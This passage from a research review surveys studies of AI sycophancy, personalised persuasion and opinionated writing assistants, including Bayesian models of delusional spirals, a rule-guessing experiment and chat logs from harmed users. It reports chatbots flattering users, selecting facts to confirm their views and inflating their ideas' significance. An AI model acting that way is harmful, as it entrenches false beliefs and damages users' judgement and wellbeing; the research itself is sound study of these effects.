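Here is a simplified example. The retired teacher thinks it equally likely that the flats will double the traffic on her road and that they won't. She tells her assistant that she suspects they will, and it replies with a reason to think so. She treats the reply as evidence of strength 1.5 to 1, meaning that she would expect such a reply 1.5 times as often if the traffic were going to double as if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, each confirming reply multiplies her odds by 1.5:

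$$\text{odds after } n \text{ replies} = \text{odds before} \times 1.5^{\,n}$$

Her odds start at 1 to 1. One reply raises them to 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent confidence. After five replies she is 88 per cent confident, and after ten she is 98 per cent confident, with odds of about 58 to 1.

Her arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 1.5 is wrong. If the assistant would have agreed with her whatever the truth about the traffic, its agreement carries no information. The right strength is 1 to 1, and after ten replies she should still be at 50 per cent.

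Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a more general result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, each person mentions one of several hypotheses, choosing it with a probability equal to their confidence in it. A chatbot then gives them an example generated as if that hypothesis were true, and they treat the example as a fresh observation of the world. The average confidence in each hypothesis across many such people does not change, so the group learns nothing. But a person who keeps receiving examples that fit one hypothesis becomes increasingly confident in it. A survey that tracked only the group's average opinion would miss this change.

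The proof assumes that people reason perfectly, except that they are wrong about where the examples come from. It doesn't assume that anyone is lazy or wants to be flattered.

### A model of delusional spirals

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate whole conversations of this kind. The user is unsure about one fact with two possible values, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

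1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of information. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot reports on one of them. With probability $\pi$, it makes whichever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the report is false. Otherwise it picks one piece at random and reports it accurately.
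4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The parameter $\pi$ measures sycophancy, from 0 for an impartial bot to 1 for one that always tries to agree. The bot isn't trying to convince the user of anything and responds only to her latest message. A user who thinks the bot is impartial gives each report a strength of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, as in the teacher's example.

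Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of $\pi$, with users who initially thought the falsehood as likely as not. They counted how often a user became at least 99 per cent confident of the falsehood, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. This almost never happened with an impartial bot, but the rate was already significantly higher at $\pi = 0.1$ and reached 50 per cent at $\pi = 1$. When $\pi = 1$, every report echoes the user's view, so users become certain of whichever view they happened to state early on.

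A comparison bot that made random claims instead of agreeable ones also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic bot did at every $\pi$ above zero. Agreement therefore does harm beyond that of false statements.

### True statements and warnings

Chandra and colleagues then limited the bot to true statements. Spirals became rarer, but their frequency still increased with $\pi$ because the bot could choose which truths to report.

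In the simulation, only 40 per cent of the information supports the false view. But a fully sycophantic bot has two true pieces of information to choose from for each reply, so when the user states the false view, it can find one that supports her 64 per cent of the time. Once she is more than about 71 per cent sure of the false view, she states it so often that most replies support it, and the conversation tends to move her further from the truth.

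The researchers also tried warning users that the bot may be sycophantic. A warned user doesn't know how often the bot is sycophantic, so she estimates that rate, $\pi$, together with the disputed fact. Warnings made spirals much rarer, but sycophancy still made them significantly more common when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the sycophancy was so obvious that users learned to discount it.

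Combining the two measures did not remove the problem either. Warned users were misled more by a sycophantic bot limited to true statements than by one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective use of facts is harder to detect statistically than invention. But the risk to a warned user is small. If she starts at even odds and understands how the bot works, probability theory implies that her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the falsehood is at most about 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The researchers respond that even a very small rate matters for a product with a billion users.

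The value of $\pi$ for a real assistant is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50 to 70 per cent, citing a benchmark of medical and mathematical questions. But according to Batista and Griffiths, models on that benchmark changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent of cases, so the rate of harmful agreement may be much lower. The simulated user also has no source of information except the bot, whereas the teacher can count the cars on her road herself.

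### A hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. A chatbot showed each participant the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked what rule produced them. The participant guessed a rule and rated how likely it was to be right. The chatbot then showed another sequence, and the process repeated until the participant had made three guesses.

The rule was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". If the chatbot then shows 8, 10, 12, the sequence seems to confirm the guess, but it fits both the guess and the real rule, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The sequence 2, 8, 14, which fits only the real rule, would show that the guess was wrong.

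| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instruction about which to choose (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The result in the last row is the most worrying, because nobody had told GPT-5.1 to agree. Its users did about as badly as users of a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses, and they became more confident. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. Most of them still failed, so their lower confidence was justified.

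A fifth chatbot was instructed to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule. Users of the ordinary model did no better, which suggests that the choice of examples hindered people more than the praise did. Although the puzzle is a good test of the mechanism, it is a poor guide to how people change beliefs that matter to them, because it took about five minutes and nobody cared about the answer.

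### Quarrels and apologies

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The experiments dealt with a question people do care about, which is whether they were in the right in a quarrel.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from "Am I the Asshole" in which the forum had blamed the person asking, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that was either agreeable or critical. The agreeable version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

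| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, compared with the critical reply | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement.

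People preferred the agreeable replies, rating them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chat and the experiment on tone, they also trusted the source 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to return to it.

Neither a warm tone nor labelling the reply as human or AI made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the label still didn't change these outcomes significantly. Labelling advice as AI-generated therefore seems to offer little protection against its influence. Agreeable advice had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

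The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral reply for comparison. The critical reply may have made people feel less right, rather than the agreeable one making them feel more right, and the experiments can't separate the two effects. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to construct. The experiments also measured people's intentions, straight after they had read or chatted, so it is unclear how many fewer apologies people actually made.

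### Political certainty

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their views had the opposite effect. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

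Rathje and colleagues attributed the changes in attitude to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversations to validation. This fits the puzzle experiment, where praise seemed to matter less than the choice of examples. If this explanation is right, removing the compliments but not the one-sided selection of facts will make an assistant less enjoyable, but it will still entrench opinions. Users are unlikely to notice the selection, since participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

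The chatbots in all these experiments followed the same instructions for everyone in a group, so the results are about agreement, not personalisation. Information about a user often makes a model more agreeable, and agreement can make people more certain. It is reasonable to infer that personalisation could make people more certain by making the assistant more agreeable, but none of these experiments tested this.

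### Learning an AI's bias

Participants in the puzzle and quarrel studies had only a few exchanges with a chatbot. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examines how a simpler kind of AI affects people over hundreds of judgements.

Researchers asked 50 people to look at groups of 12 faces, each group shown for half a second, and judge whether the group looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

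The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced a 3-point bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. The random labels gave it nothing else to learn, so it matched the most labels by always giving the more common answer.

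New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. They answered, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. Before seeing any of the network's answers, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. By the last block of trials, 61.4 per cent of their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that group, were "more sad". They had learned its bias rather than just copying its answers. People who saw other humans' answers showed no such shift.

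In another task, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates about as much as a biased one distorted them, but participants reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. People can therefore misjudge how much an AI influences them, particularly when the influence is bad.

A personalised assistant also learns from a few noisy choices, so it could exaggerate a user's slight leaning and teach the exaggerated version back to them. Glickman and Sharot did not test this. Their network learned from one group of people and influenced a different group, and the task involved snap judgements about which nobody had strong views.

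### People who reported delusional spirals

The best evidence on long conversations about things that mattered a great deal to the user comes from people who were harmed. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, including one who died by suicide. Many came from a support group. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, and about half the logs involved invented scientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel.

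A language model sorted the 391,562 messages using 28 categories. It found sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance. The chatbots often restated what the user had said, extended it, and declared it important. The user then had a larger idea to bring to the next message, which is similar to the loop in Chandra and colleagues' model.

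Conversations also continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to send them.

The logs show what a spiral looks like, but they can't show how common spirals are or whether sycophancy caused these ones. People joined the study because they had been harmed, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion. They had no comparison group of unharmed users, and the same chatbots may have been just as sycophantic with millions of them. The count of sycophantic messages also includes summaries of what the user had said, which any good listener might offer. The language model's labels agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time, and much less often for some categories.

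### Changing sides and growing surer

A chatbot that disagrees with people can change more opinions than one that agrees, which seems odd if agreement is so influential. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people discuss whether economic growth can help protect the environment. A chatbot running GPT-3.5 opposed each participant's arguments, reinforced them, or gave points on both sides.

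| Chatbot | Participants | Changed their stated position | Trust in the chatbot, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 27 | 59% | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 33% | 5.17 |
| Balanced | 29 | 31% | 5.49 |

The opposing chatbot changed significantly more positions than the balanced one. Its 26-point lead over the reinforcing chatbot was not statistically significant, although the paper's summary implies that it was. With 27 people in each group, that lead could be partly luck. Surprisingly, a third of people changed position after talking to a chatbot that agreed with them. About the same share did so in the balanced group, so many of these changes may have come from thinking about the question for a few minutes.

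Song and colleagues counted a change when someone moved between agreeing, disagreeing and being unsure. This misses changes in confidence that leave a person's answer the same, which can be much larger. Someone who is 55 per cent sure that growth helps falls to 45 per cent after one contrary reply that shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, and the study would probably record a change. Someone who starts at 60 per cent and gets six confirming replies of the same strength rises to 94 per cent, and the study would record no change. So these results don't conflict with those of Rathje and colleagues, who measured extremity and certainty.

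The reinforcing chatbot did affect how people talked. Participants then discussed the same question with a person whom the researchers had told to disagree with them. Those who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement in 49 per cent of exchanges, compared with 31 per cent for those who had used the opposing one. An agreeable chatbot may therefore make people more agreeable in the ten minutes after they use it.

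In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave AI advice to 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. The model was measurably sycophantic, flattering users and offering more considerations on the side they already favoured. Yet on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most of the experts they surveyed had predicted.

One possible explanation is that people have usually already thought of the arguments for their own side. If an assistant gives the teacher four reasons to oppose the flats and one to support them, the reason to support them may be the only one that is new to her. Advice that leans towards the user's view could therefore still moderate it, if it includes an argument from the other side. The participants in the number puzzle had no such arguments to start with, and the sequences that GPT-5.1 showed them rarely gave them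 the information they lacked.

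## Do personalised assistants influence people more than generic ones?

Personalised assistants sometimes influence people more than generic ones do, but in most experiments the extra influence is small or undetectable. The clearest exception is an experiment in which an AI argued for a fixed conclusion and tied its arguments to facts about each person's life.

An experiment can answer this question only if it compares assistants that have different information about the user but are otherwise the same. Even the generic assistant adapts to what the user says during the conversation, so the comparison shows the additional effect of a profile or a memory.

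### Five days of relationship advice

In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile based on a long survey, or neither.

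Participants noticed the personalisation. On a seven-point scale, they rated the memory chatbot 0.80 points more personalised than the generic one, and the profile chatbot 0.94 points more. But they did not feel closer to the personalised chatbots than to the generic one. They rated closeness by choosing one of seven pictures of overlapping circles. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points over the five days in the generic group, and at much the same rate in the other two. Averaged over the study, the largest gap in closeness between any two groups was 0.06 points.

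The researchers measured over-reliance with a final task in which people listed uses for a paperclip and expected a bonus for valid ones. An AI offered 20 suggestions, half of which were meant to be impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. People who had used a personalised chatbot did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests. The task is also a rough measure of over-reliance. A magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle, which was one of the supposedly impossible uses, and everyone received the same suggestions, so nothing in the task was personalised.

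After the first conversation, people with personalised chatbots were less willing to act on the advice. On a seven-point scale, the memory group scored 0.34 points lower than the generic group, and the profile group 0.39 points lower. Willingness rose in all three groups over the following days, fastest in the profile group, which closed roughly half of its gap with the generic group.

The memory group's chatbot had no memories to use on the first day, so that group's result can't be explained by Akbulut and colleagues' suggestion that people may resist advice from a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. The chatbot did have instructions on how to personalise, including one to make very few of its answers generic. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the different instructions may explain the gap. The profile group's gap is almost the same size, so the instructions may account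 for most of it too. The groups also differed in more than personal information, because the printed instructions for the personalised chatbots, unlike those for the generic one, included matching the user's tone and avoiding catastrophising.

Personalisation may also have affected how much people revealed. Participants in all three groups described their conversations as increasingly intimate, with no difference between groups. But when a language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts they disclosed, the count rose faster in the memory group. That group averaged 3.34, against 3.04 in the generic group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences. If the effect is real, a memory-based assistant could gradually collect more information for its user model than a generic one, without its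 conversations feeling more intimate to the user.

The study's most surprising result was that, over five days, people in the generic and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while the profile group's comfort with friends and experts did not fall. Measured relative to comfort with the chatbot, the profile group's comfort with experts ended 0.30 points above the generic group's, a significant difference. Its comfort with friends ended 0.25 points above, which was not significant. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot drawing on a bank of survey answers seems more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person.

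Most of the other changes came with repeated use, whichever chatbot people had. People rated the chatbot as more competent and useful each day, and by the end they found it more acceptable to seek friendship from an AI or tell it intimate things. Both personalised groups ended up slightly less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than the generic group was. Every participant used a chatbot, however, so some of the changes could have come from thinking about relationships for five days rather than from using the chatbot.

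This study is good evidence that a few days of personalisation do not make people feel much closer to a chatbot. It provides little evidence about beliefs, because the researchers did not measure whether anyone's view of a friend or partner changed.

### Tailoring the style or the argument

An assistant trying to persuade the retired teacher to support the flats could tailor its *style*, using the short, warm sentences she likes. Or it could tailor its *argument*, for instance by pointing out that her former pupils can't afford to live in the town.

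Rahman and colleagues tested two kinds of tailoring separately in their stock-ranking experiment. For half of the 240 participants, the AI matched its style to their personality, so an extravert got exclamation marks and emojis. For half, chosen independently of the first split, it tied every reply to a fact about the person's life, such as their job, age or income. Sixty people got both kinds of tailoring and sixty got neither. In every group, the AI had the participant's initial ranking and reasons, and made its points in the same order.

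| Outcome | Style not matched | Style matched | Argument not tailored | Argument tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (4 at most) | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Average shift in likelihood of investing, towards the AI's ranking | 29.2 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Felt influenced by the AI, out of 7 | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |
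| Thought the AI's ranking was right, out of 7 | 5.46 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 5.42 |

Tailoring the argument clearly changed people's rankings, but matching the style did not reliably do so. For style matching, the 12.5-point difference in how many people changed their ranking was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests, and people with a style-matched AI moved no closer to its ranking.

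The test of style was weaker, though. People's ratings of how far the AI had adapted to their situation rose by more than 2 points out of 7 when it tailored its arguments, but their ratings of how well it suited their way of talking rose by only half a point when it matched their style. A more noticeable change of style might have had more effect. Style might also matter more over months of use than in one conversation of up to ten minutes.

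The third row of the table complicates the main result, because tailoring seemed to add nothing on a finer scale. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each stock, from 0 to 100. The researchers took the change for the AI's top stock and subtracted the change for its bottom stock. This measure moved by about 27 points towards the AI's ranking whether or not the argument was tailored, so the AI was persuasive even without tailoring. The two results may differ because a ranking can flip after a tiny change of mind if two stocks were nearly tied. The difference may also be noise, since the data can't rule out tailoring having an effect of up to about 10 points in either direction.

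People who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, even though they were less inclined to think it was right. Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones. The researchers found no significant difference in how well tailoring worked between the groups in either comparison. Participants had no money at stake. They gave their second ranking straight after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changes would last.

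### Personalised political persuasion

Earlier research gave some reason to expect larger effects. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments published by Matz and others in 2024, in which ChatGPT wrote advertisements, political appeals and health messages to suit readers' psychological profiles. Readers found these more persuasive than generic messages, and they also affected how much readers were willing to pay or donate. But these were single messages, and readers can find a message persuasive without being persuaded by it.

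Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 study of short online debates by Salvi and others. An AI given its opponents' demographic details changed their views more often than human debaters did, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of debating an AI. Rahman and colleagues also cite experiments in which political messages written for a reader's profile were no more persuasive than untargeted ones.

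The largest test is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three studies, 76,977 adults in Britain rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, and most then talked to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of a position chosen in advance. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers tried three ways of personalising them:

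- They added the person's initial opinion, and the reasons they gave for it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with information about the person, including age, party and political knowledge.
- They trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind. At each turn it picked the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies, sometimes with the person's information and sometimes without.

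Averaged over all methods, personalisation added only 0.43 points to the change in opinion (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any study, including the third, which is close to what people fear most from personalised AI because it selects each reply for its predicted effect on one person's opinion.

Other choices mattered much more. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, and two versions of GPT-4o with different training differed by 3.5 points. Each additional factual claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so personalisation was worth roughly one or two extra claims. (The claims did not have to be true. The models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate.)

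This is strong evidence that adding a profile to a persuasive AI makes little difference to its effect on political opinions in one conversation. But the reward model was trained on how thousands of other people changed their minds, and had only a short description of the person being persuaded, not months of that person's own reactions.

### Memory and warmth over four weeks

An assistant's memory could influence people more over a longer relationship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship by adding a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. At one extreme it was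 friendly and claimed to have feelings, and at the other it was cold and formal. They separately randomised whether the chatbot could use the person's earlier conversations, and whether the conversations were about emotional topics or British politics.

The chatbot's access to earlier conversations made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, but its manner did. On 100-point scales, people found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, and were 6 points sadder when conversations ended. A chatbot can therefore make people more attached to it by treating everyone warmly, without remembering anything about them.

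This warmth became less appealing over time. Users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, while sadness at the end of conversations kept growing. Ratings from a single session would therefore have overestimated how much people would like the chatbot a month later and underestimated how attached they would become.

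Akbulut and colleagues report that participants in this trial whose chatbot had memory saw it more as a friend than a tool, and that their views about AI consciousness in general also changed. So memory may change what people think an assistant is without making them like it more.

### What use alone can change

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, show how much can change without any difference in personalisation. Working with OpenAI, they randomly assigned 981 people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human.

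| Conversation topic | Would choose an AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

These preferences hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics with ChatGPT every day, so the change in the personal group seems to have come from talking about themselves. However, the personal group was already keener on AI before the first conversation, by more than random assignment would usually produce. Many people had dropped out or been excluded, which may have made the groups less alike. The difference between the groups remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences.

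People also became more likely to choose AI when ChatGPT had validated their feelings more often. The validation may have changed their preferences, or people who were already growing to like ChatGPT may have told it more about their feelings and so received more validation.

A single conversation can have a similar effect. In two further experiments by Shi and colleagues, people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared both among people who had originally asked for a human and among those who had asked for an AI.

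A user who confides in a personalised assistant for a month may well end up preferring it to her friends, but a generic chatbot might have had the same effect.

### Learning from the user's own ratings

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers gave the assistant a profile, a stated opinion or a summary of past conversations. The summaries could include a complaint from an earlier day, but nobody trained the assistant on the individual user's ratings.

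The exception is the PRISM-X study by Kirk and colleagues. For each person, the personalised model learned ten artificial "words" from the ratings that person had given two years earlier, and placed them in front of that person's questions. People liked this model only slightly more than one trained on everybody's ratings.

The same study compared this method with the most common way of personalising an assistant, which is to supply it with a profile of the user. A fourth model received either the person's demographic details alone or those details and a summary of their past preferences. People preferred both models trained on ratings to this one. On personalisation in general, they also said they preferred being asked what they like to having it inferred from their demographics, chat history or psychology.

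There is still no good evidence on whether an assistant that learns from one person's ratings changes that person's beliefs more than a generic assistant would. PRISM-X measured which chatbot people preferred, not whether it changed their beliefs. The persuasion experiments measured changes in belief, but their assistants were not trained on each participant's feedback.

### Why the results differ

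| Study | What the assistant had about the user | Trained on that user's ratings? | Arguing for a set conclusion? | Length | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Survey profile or earlier conversations | No | No | Five days | None detected on closeness or over-reliance; less willingness to take advice at first |
| Rahman and colleagues | Life circumstances and values, or personality | No | Yes | Up to ten minutes | More changed rankings when the argument was tailored |
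| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and reasons, sometimes with demographics | No | Yes | About nine minutes | 0.43 points more change in opinion |
| Kirk and colleagues (2025) | Earlier conversations | No | No | Four weeks | None detected on appeal or helpfulness |
| Kirk and colleagues (2026) | Patterns learned from old ratings | Yes | No | About an hour | Slightly higher ratings than training on everybody's |

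Part of the difference comes from whether the AI had a goal. A chatbot helping someone think about a friendship isn't arguing for a particular conclusion, so it doesn't use the person's details to support one. The results on relationship advice therefore don't show that tailoring would fail if a company gave the assistant something to sell.

How the AI used the information also mattered. Akbulut and colleagues told their chatbots to personalise subtly and not to state what they had learned about the user. Rahman and colleagues told theirs to mention a fact about the user's life in every reply and connect it to a point about the stocks. The second approach had a more visible effect, which isn't surprising, but few people would tolerate an assistant that mentioned their income band in every answer.

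Both persuasion experiments gave the AI a goal and material for tailoring its arguments, so those features don't explain why the results differed. The most likely explanation is the task. In the stock experiment, participants ranked anonymous companies they had just learned about. There was no right answer, and a small nudge could change the order. Political opinions usually rest on years of experience and argument, which a reference to someone's age or job is unlikely to outweigh. Chance may also have played a part. The stock experiment had only 240 participants, so the tailored arguments could have raised the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking by as little as a quarter or more than tripled them. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate deserves much more weight for political opinions, but Rahman and colleagues' result is the better guide for unfamiliar choices between similar products,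 which assistants are often asked about.

Neither persuasion experiment tested the process described in earlier sections, in which information about the user makes an assistant more agreeable and its agreement makes the user more certain. Their AIs argued for a position chosen in advance, whether or not the user already held it. A small effect in these experiments therefore doesn't imply a small effect when an assistant reinforces a view the user already holds, such as the teacher's opposition to the flats.

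Duration is the hardest difference to assess. An extra 0.43 points from one conversation would be trivial if it faded, but not if it built up over hundreds of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month, and 36 to 42 per cent of the total effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. The small share due to personalisation might fade faster or slower. Repeated conversations might also add less each time, as people hear fewer new arguments or get used to an assistant that often mentions their job.

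## How do AI writing suggestions change what people express?

AI writing suggestions change which points people make and how confidently they make them. In several experiments, they also changed what people later said they believed. Unlike a chatbot's arguments, a suggested sentence can change what someone tells others without first persuading her, because she only has to leave it in her text.

Suppose the retired teacher begins a letter to the council with "My main concern is" and stops to think. Her assistant suggests "the extra traffic outside the primary school". Because she sees this before deciding what to write, she may never find out how she would have finished the sentence. Accepting the suggestion takes one key press, while composing an alternative takes effort, so she may accept it even if it is only close to what she meant. After writing that traffic is her main concern, she may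 come to believe it. According to *self-perception theory*, people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, especially when they don't already have a firm view.

### From composing to judging

To study what happens as people write, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, asked 19 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Their editor finished their sentences using suggestions from GPT-3, which had been told to argue for one side. Immediately afterwards, each person watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking.

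The suggestions appeared when writers paused for a second or two, usually to work out what to say next. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. People then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is much easier than working out what they think about social media. One participant had planned to write mostly about its benefits but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". After accepting a suggestion, people often reworded it or added a personal story but kept its main point.

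Some participants rejected suggestions and argued against them, but they were still writing about a subject the assistant had raised. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, though they couldn't control which ideas the assistant suggested.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 earlier writing sessions. People with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, apparently because reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved. If someone saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, the odds that their post mentioned it were about four times as high. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the analysis counted only words the person had typed.

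Some of that association must come from the writer's influence on the suggestions, since a person who starts typing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People given suggestions in favour of social media wrote more about global connections, and people given suggestions against it wrote more about addiction and bullying.

### Autocomplete with an opinion

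The logs came from the experiment that started this line of research, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly assigned 1,506 Americans to write about social media with an assistant that supported it, with one that criticised it, or without an assistant. Separate judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence, and the writers answered a survey about their own views.

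People whose assistant supported social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that it is good for society, and those whose assistant criticised it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In the survey, 45 per cent of the supportive assistant's users said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The critical assistant moved answers about as far in the other direction. The assistants shifted people's writing by about 0.5 standard deviations and their survey answers by about 0.2, so the posts made people's views look more different than they were.

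Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner, and this explains part of the result. The assistant's opinion most affected people who finished in under 160 seconds. But it also clearly affected those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences. On average, people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 2,582 people and more topics. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from the study. When a participant typed "In my view", the assistant continued the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

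*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first of two experiments, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote without help, one received an AI assistant's suggestions in favour of testing, and one read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing alone. Those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those who had no help. The list had a weaker effect.

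Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the influence comes partly from people working the biased view into their own writing. Timing could also matter, because readers saw the list once, while writers kept getting suggestions whenever they were searching for words. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted no suggested words. This subgroup is weaker evidence than the randomly assigned groups, because people chose whether to accept suggestions. But the result fits what Bhat and colleagues found, since a suggestion can determine what a writer thinks about next even if she refuses it.

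In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This let the researchers measure changes in each person's views, which Jakesch and colleagues could not do. The views of people who used the assistant shifted towards the position its suggestions supported, and the control group's views did not change.

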